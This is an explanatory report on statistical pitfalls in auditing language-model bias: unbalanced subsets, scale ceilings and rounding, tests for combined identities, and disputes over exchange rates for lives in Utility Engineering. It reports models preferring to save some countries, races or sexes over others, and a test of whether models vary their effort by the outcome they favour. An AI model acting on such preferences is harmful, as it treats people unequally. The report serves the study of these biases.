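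The real cause was a mistake in how the researchers matched names to applications. They went through both in a regular order, and because the number of names in the schedule and the number of applications shared a common factor, each application was always paired with the same subset of names. Similarly, if the suits in a deck repeat in order, dealing it to four players gives each player only one suit. The mistake in matching meant that Black names appeared more often on weaker applications.

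The table uses the average ratings for the wording that seemed to produce bias. The second row gives the usual ratings of the applications that each group of names happened to receive.

| | Black names | White names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating with the new wording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 |
| Usual rating of those applications | 2.96 | 3.39 | −0.43 |
| Change | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.01 |

The difference in quality explains the whole gap. (The statistical model's figure of −0.32 is closer to zero than the simple difference of −0.42, probably because the model already allowed for part of the difference between applications.) When the researchers compared both groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording on the racial gap was −0.01 points. They then reassigned the names so that every application had an equal number of names from each group, and again found almost no gap.

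This is the same problem as comparing the default rates of borrowers with different incomes. Researchers can easily miss it in a matched-pair audit because they wrote or chose every case and may assume the cases are balanced. The full set of applications was balanced, with an average rating of 3.18 for both groups, but the smaller sample for the rewording test was not. Auditors therefore need to check the balance of every subset they analyse.

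Cases can also become unequal after an auditor has assigned them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges saw true and false answers in Turkish and English. A length limit accidentally cut one model's false answers to a few words. The resulting 32-point difference between the languages looked statistically robust.

### Interactions on a scale that ends at 5

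A claim that bias depends on the format, the wording or a second identity describes an interaction. To test it, an auditor measures the gap under two conditions and subtracts one from the other. This subtraction can mislead if the answers are on a scale with end points, even when the cases are perfectly balanced.

Suppose a model rates applicants from 1 to 5 and always takes 1 point off for Black applicants. A friendlier instruction then raises everyone's score by 1.5 points.

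| | White applicant | Black applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Friendlier instruction, no upper limit | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Friendlier instruction, scores cut off at 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The bias is the same under both instructions, but the friendlier one seems to halve it. The same error can hide an increase in bias. If the friendlier instruction made the model take 1.3 points off the Black applicant's score, the applicant would score 4.2 and the gap would be 0.8. The bias would have grown by 0.3 points but would appear to have shrunk by 0.2.

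This ceiling effect can occur even when a group's average is well below 5, since half its members may score 5 and the other half 2.

Rounding can do the same in the middle of a scale. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hidden score of 2.2 that rises by 0.2 for each of two identities. Either identity alone raises the score to 2.4, which rounds to 2, while both together raise it to 2.6, which rounds to 3. Neither identity seems to matter alone, but together they appear to add a whole point.

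Economists call subtracting one gap from another a *difference in differences*, and often use it to study the effects of policies over time. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that nearly all the usual methods assume a linear outcome, which is inappropriate for ordered categories such as ratings. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, say that outcomes that are counts or have a cut-off cause similar problems, and recommend statistical models designed for the type of outcome.

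*CoMPASS* (2026), which measures how far chatbots encourage users' one-sided emotional attachments, shows how much a judge's use of the rating scale can matter. Two judges scored the same replies, and each preregistered test subtracted a chatbot's score in a control condition from its score in a treatment condition. The second judge rarely gave a zero, so the average control score was 1.21, compared with 0.29 from the first judge.

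Raising the control scores left less room for the treatment to increase them, especially for Claude models, which had the lowest control scores. The estimated effect had different signs under the two judges in 7 of 24 comparisons. Under the second judge, both Claude models seemed to encourage attachment less in the treatment condition than in the control.

A floor alone can't explain that reversal. If replies that encourage more attachment never score lower than replies that encourage less, a floor can shrink a difference to zero but can't change its sign. The researchers suspect that the second judge applied one clause of the scoring guide too broadly. Both judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, so *CoMPASS* treats the order as its main finding and the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

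In Lukk's result, the upper limit on ratings could make an advantage for Asian claimants look smaller, but it could not turn that advantage into a penalty. The more likely explanations are chance, a real change in the models' behaviour, or some other feature of the ranking task.

An auditor can check whether the end of a scale causes an effect by looking at cases far from that end. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how earlier scores influence AI judges on a five-point scale. In one condition the judges' scores fell, most of all where the original scores were near the maximum. But scores away from the maximum also fell, by an average of 0.23 points, so the ceiling could not fully explain the drop.

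Another check is to refit the data with a *Tobit model*, which treats a recorded 5 as "5 or more" and a recorded 1 as "1 or less". *The As-If Machine* (2026) did this in two experiments on whether personalised AI scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks. In the second experiment, the share of participants who gave the highest rating for support for spending to reduce a risk rose from 3.8 to 10.7 per cent. Using the Tobit model increased the estimated effect on support only from 0.49 to 0.53 standard deviations, so the ceiling had hidden little of the effect. The correction depends on assumptions about the answers that the scale cut off, and becomes less reliable when there are many such answers.

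### Combined identities

Some of the most important claims about interactions concern people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw wrote in 1989 that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". An audit can test for something like this by measuring whether a model's treatment of a combination of identities differs from what the separate effects of each identity would predict.

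Many audits use a weaker criterion, flagging a combination of identities if the model's answers about it are further from the average, or from some other reference group, than its answers about either identity alone. Rahul and colleagues show that this criterion can flag a combination even when the two identities do not interact. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add up, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. Her distance from the reference is the square root of 3² + 4², or 5, which is more than 3 or 4, so the criterion flags the combination.

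The criterion can also miss real interactions. Suppose being a woman raises the anxiety rating by 3 points and being Muslim lowers it by 4, so the two effects add up to −1. If the model lowers the rating by 3 points for Muslim women, there is an interaction of 2 points. But the criterion doesn't flag it, because −3 is closer to zero than −4.

Rahul and colleagues propose an additive test instead:

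1. Fit a model in which each identity has its own effect and the effects add up.
2. Measure how far the average answers for each combination are from this prediction.
3. Create artificial datasets that keep the separate effects but randomly flip the sign of whatever the model could not explain. This cancels any interactions and leaves the noise.
4. Flag a combination only if its distance, adjusted for the size of the group, is larger than the largest one in 95 per cent of the artificial datasets.

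To compare the methods, the researchers built 150 synthetic datasets from language models' answers. Each dataset had 738 combinations of two identities, which had separate effects but did not interact. The researchers then added interactions to some datasets to see how many each method found.

| Method | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard criterion, labels shuffled | 66.1 | 48% |
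| Standard criterion, separate effects kept | 0.03 | 32% |
| Additive test | 0.09 | 84% |

The first method judges significance by shuffling the identity labels between people. This removes both the separate effects and the interactions, so it tests whether identity matters at all. The second method uses the artificial datasets from the additive test, which removes the false flags, but the criterion still measures the wrong distance. The 84 per cent probably overstates how well the additive test detects interactions, because the planted interactions copied a pattern that the test had already found in real answers. When the whole interaction was in a single question, the test found 53 per cent.

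Rounding the answers to whole numbers also made the additive test less reliable. The test flagged at least one combination in 20 per cent of rounded datasets with nothing planted, or 40 per cent if interactions created by rounding also count as false. In a control that kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, the rate fell to 4.7 per cent. The test was therefore detecting interactions that exist in the recorded answers but not in the underlying scores. Rahul and colleagues advise confirming any single flag with a model for ordered categories.

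They then applied the test to 13 open models' answers about 10,000 fictional Indian people, who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. The models predicted how each person would fill in personality and mental health questionnaires. The standard criterion flagged an average of 52 combinations per model and the additive test flagged 22, but only about 9 were flagged by both.

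Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the largest interactions in every model. For example, a typical model scored queer transgender people 0.28 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. Only about half of the flagged combinations reappeared in a fresh sample of personas, but the main ones nearly always did. The interactions had the same direction in statistical models for ordered categories, so the limits of the scale do not explain the result.

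The researchers also wrote four versions of the same person, changing one label, the other, both or neither, and kept everything else identical. All 13 models again showed an interaction between being transgender and being queer. Twelve models also showed an interaction between caste and class, which the main test had missed because too few personas had each combination.

These results are stronger evidence that the identities interact than of which group benefits from the interaction. When Rahul and colleagues reworded the prompts, most models still showed the main interactions, but the lower anxiety scores for queer transgender people weakened or disappeared in most of them. An auditor who used only the original wording might have reported that the effects of the two identities partly cancel out.

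## The value GPT-4o seemed to put on lives in different countries

Some audits ask a model to choose whom to save. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. Of the 11 countries on the paper's chart, Nigeria ranked highest and the United States lowest. Commentators summarised the result as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives at about 20 times American ones.

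Each option saves lives and an auditor has no base rate to condition on, so a consistent preference for one country when the numbers of lives are equal would be bias in this report's sense. It is less clear how large the preference was, or how the model interpreted the question.

### From choices to an exchange rate

Each question described two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country from terminal illness or saving some number in another. The model had to say which "implied state of the world" it preferred, and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

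They then gave every outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next, with an average μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50 per cent. A computer looks for the averages and variances that best reproduce the model's choices.

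Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each country, relating utility to the number of people saved, *N*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* · ln(*N*) + *b*

The slope *a* measures how much the number of lives matters. The constant *b* is the utility of saving one person, because ln(1) is zero. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of people in two countries that have the same utility. Suppose that both curves have the same slope. Then *N*₁ people in the first country are worth as much as *N*₂ in the second when

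*a* · ln(*N*₁) + *b*₁ = *a* · ln(*N*₂) + *b*₂

Rearranging gives ln(*N*₂/*N*₁) = (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*, so

*N*₂/*N*₁ = exp( (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a* )

The rate therefore depends on how much the country matters relative to the number of lives. It can be high because the country has a large effect on the model's choices, or because the number has hardly any effect. The table shows two invented models, both with a difference of 0.3 between Nigeria and the United States. The percentages assume that every outcome has a variance of 1.

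| | Flat curve, *a* = 0.1 | Steeper curve, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses 1 Nigerian over 1 American | 58% | 58% |
| Chooses 1 Nigerian over 10 Americans | 52% | 27% |
| Chooses 1 Nigerian over 100 Americans | 45% | 8% |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 20 | 1.8 |

When the numbers of people are equal, the two models behave identically. The first model's exchange rate is 20 because the number of people saved barely affects its choices. It would choose to save 1 American over 100 Americans 37 per cent of the time. The mortgage audit's figure of 120 credit-score points was large for a similar reason.

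A flat curve also magnifies errors. If the true difference is between 0.2 and 0.4, the rate is between 7 and 55 with a slope of 0.1, but between 1.5 and 2.2 with a slope of 0.5. The researchers dropped any curve whose mean squared error was above 0.05. This removes bad fits, but a curve that is off by 0.22 at a typical point would still pass, and shifting one whole curve by that much would multiply the rate by 9 if the slope were 0.1.

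If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number of people. With slopes of 0.5 for Nigeria and 0.4 for the United States, and the same *b*, 10 Nigerians would be worth about 18 Americans, but 1,000 Nigerians would be worth about 5,600.

The formula can produce absurd figures. In a companion chart about the wellbeing of particular individuals, one exchange rate is 6.4 × 10²¹. Utilities in these experiments ran from about −3 to 3, and with a slope of 0.05, a difference of 2.5 is enough to produce a rate that high. Getting such a figure means extending the curve far beyond any choice an experiment could sensibly offer.

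The exchange rate alone cannot show whether GPT-4o had a flat curve or a strong preference between countries. An audit that reports such rates should therefore also give the slopes of the curves and the model's choices between equal numbers of lives.

### A reworded question

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic reran the experiment with the researchers' released code and suspected that the models were misreading the question. The original prompt had the model choose which of two observations about the world was preferable, without stating what happens to the other group. A model could take the options as two pieces of news that could both be true.

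The critic therefore spelled out both halves of each option. Instead of offering 600 Christians saved or 500 Muslims saved, the new version offered 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dead, or the reverse. These are GPT-4o's exchange rates under the two wordings, with Japan and atheists as the reference points:

| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (Japan = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
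| United States (Japan = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 12 | 2.0 |
| Muslims (atheists = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christians (atheists = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Christian lives per Muslim life | 9 | 1.8 |

Even with the original wording, GPT-4o's answers in the rerun implied that one Nigerian life was worth about 12 American lives, not 20. With the new wording, the ratio fell to 2. The order stayed the same in both comparisons, but the critic gave no margins of error and was unsure whether the remaining gap between atheists and Christians was more than noise.

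The paper's first author replied that the original wording was deliberate, because the aim was to measure how good each piece of news was compared with an assumed normal state of the world. This makes the result harder to interpret as the value of a life. The critic gave the example of news that someone has survived malaria. If the person is in Nigeria, this is only good news. If the person is in the United States, it also implies that an American caught malaria, which is rare there and could mean an outbreak. Someone could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerians more.

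Different background risks are a poor explanation for the gap that remained after the rewording, because both reworded options describe the same sick people in both countries and so give the same information about who is ill. Background risks might explain part of the gap that disappeared, but so might the clearer statement of the trade-off, and the rerun cannot separate the two. The critic reworded the question to make clear that saving one group meant losing the other, and raised the malaria example only later, as an argument. Nobody in the exchange varied the risk of death in each country to see whether the answers changed.

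The first author also objected that terminal illness, unlike malaria, is common everywhere. To check that differences in health care were not affecting the answers, the researchers had tried adding that the people "would otherwise die", and found that the exchange rates barely changed. The author thought this phrase already made the trade-off clear. The critic replied that, judging by the released code, the published chart came from the version without the phrase, and that if the trade-off had been clear in the original, the effect of the rewording would be hard to explain. They did not resolve either point.

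The updated version of *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across seven languages, different labels for the options and different phrasings of the question. This is good evidence that the overall ranking of outcomes was stable, but weak evidence that the exchange rates were. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and such large differences dominate a correlation. Halving the preference between two countries would barely change the correlation, but would cut an exchange rate from 20 to 4.5.

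### A neutral answer and a forced one

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the gap depended on forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders, and rate its preference on either a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint or a four-point scale without one.

On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. On the four-point scale, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its answers in response to the format, and warn against treating such answers as inherent biases.

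GPT-4o clearly chose equality when it could, but this doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless. Mazeika and colleagues had already written that the model might deny preferring one country if asked outright, and a neutral option makes that denial easy. A neutral answer, like a tie in a ranking, can also hide a slight preference.

A slight preference used to break ties also doesn't explain an exchange rate of 10. Suppose a model values all lives equally, always prefers to save more people, and picks Japan over the United States only when the numbers are equal. It would choose 2 Americans over 1 Japanese person, so its exchange rate would be close to 1. For the rate to be 10, the model must also favor Japan in some choices where more Americans would be saved. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so their experiment cannot show why country outweighed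 the number of people.

The researchers respond to the objection about forced choice by saying that their method can record indifference. In the updated paper, GPT-4o chose whichever option came first when offered $3,000 or a car. It consistently chose the car over $1,000, and $10,000 over the car. The model seems to express indifference by always choosing the first option, "A", and averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better with this averaging.

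This convincingly answers the objection that the method turns every tie into a preference. If GPT-4o had answered "A" whichever country came first, the exchange rates would have been close to 1. The model might still have declined to choose in most real situations, but a question with only two permitted answers cannot show that.

The first author's most important concession in the same discussion was that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, though the author gave no figures. The author compared answers without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgments. A hospital that lets a model reason before making a decision about patients should therefore not expect the published ratios to apply.

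### Newer models

Neither the rewording nor the neutral option made the preferences disappear from later tests. In October 2025 a replication applied a similar method to newer models and to more kinds of groups, with these results:

| Model | Comparison | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | White lives per non-white life | about 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White lives per Black life | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White lives per South Asian life | 18 |
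| GPT-5 Mini | Men's lives per woman's life | 4.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Men's lives per woman's life | about 1.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Race and sex | close to 1 |

GPT-5 treated the non-white groups almost equally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed much the same racial pattern. xAI's Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that was roughly even-handed on both race and sex.

The result for Grok is a useful control because forced choices and logarithmic curves did not produce large ratios for it. The calculation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between the other models' answers about white and non-white people.

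However, the replication shares the original's weaknesses, and one comparison suggests that the models were responding partly to the wording. In a test about immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" second from last, though the two labels describe largely the same people. This makes little sense as a judgment about whose life is worth more, but would be expected if the model favoured whatever the text described in friendlier terms. "White" and "Black" may carry similar associations.

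*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, also had consistent preferences between countries. Their three highest-ranked outcomes in this category always involved saving 60 people, mostly in poorer countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, Sudan and Bangladesh. The lowest-ranked always involved saving one person, in countries such as Russia, Saudi Arabia and Norway. The top and bottom outcomes can't be compared directly because they involve different numbers of people, but the number saved can't explain which countries ranked highest among the outcomes that saved 60.

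The published examples for religion allow a rough estimate of the slope. DeepSeek V3.2 gave saving 1,000 Christians a utility of 2.49 and saving one Christian a utility of −2.57. Dividing the difference by ln(1,000) gives a slope of about 0.73. Saving one Hindu had a utility of −2.87, which is 0.30 lower than for one Christian. If the slopes are equal, that comes to about 1.5 Hindu lives per Christian life. The difference in utility is the same as in the invented example above, but the ratio is modest because the curve here is much steeper. Other pairs of religions may be further apart.

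The direction also varied between models. Saving one Christian had the lowest utility, or tied for the lowest, in five of the seven models, while saving 1,000 Christians had the highest in DeepSeek V3.2. An auditor who averaged results across the models could miss such disagreements.

### From stated preference to behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether these preferences affect a model's work. They asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They promised the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving people in a named country, if its text won a competition. Three AI judges then compared pairs of texts from the same task, one written for an outcome the model had ranked highly and the other for an outcome it had ranked low. The judges did not see the promises.

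The text with the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties, about what chance would produce. The method could detect differences in effort, because urging the model to do its best raised the win rate to 76.8 per cent. Promising a harmful outcome lowered it to 40.5 per cent.

This is good evidence against the idea that the models work harder to save the people they prefer. It is weaker evidence about whether they discriminate, because a model can put equal effort into every essay and still recommend one patient over another. Testing for discrimination would require a matched-pair audit of realistic decisions about patients.

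Later tests support the direction of the preference more than its size. GPT-4o still favoured Nigeria over the United States when the question spelled out who would die, and several later models also ranked people differently by country, race or sex. But rewording the question in the rerun reduced the rate from 12 American lives per Nigerian life to 2, and the first author expected reasoning to bring such rates closer to 1. The claim that GPT-4o valued one Nigerian as much as 20 Americans therefore does not reliably describe what the model would do.

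A smaller preference could still cause harm. If a hospital used a model with a slight preference to choose between equally sick patients, the model would repeatedly favour the same group. The hospital would need to know how often the model chose each group when everything else was equal. In the invented example, the model chose the favoured group 58 per cent of the time, whether the exchange rate was 20 or 1.8.
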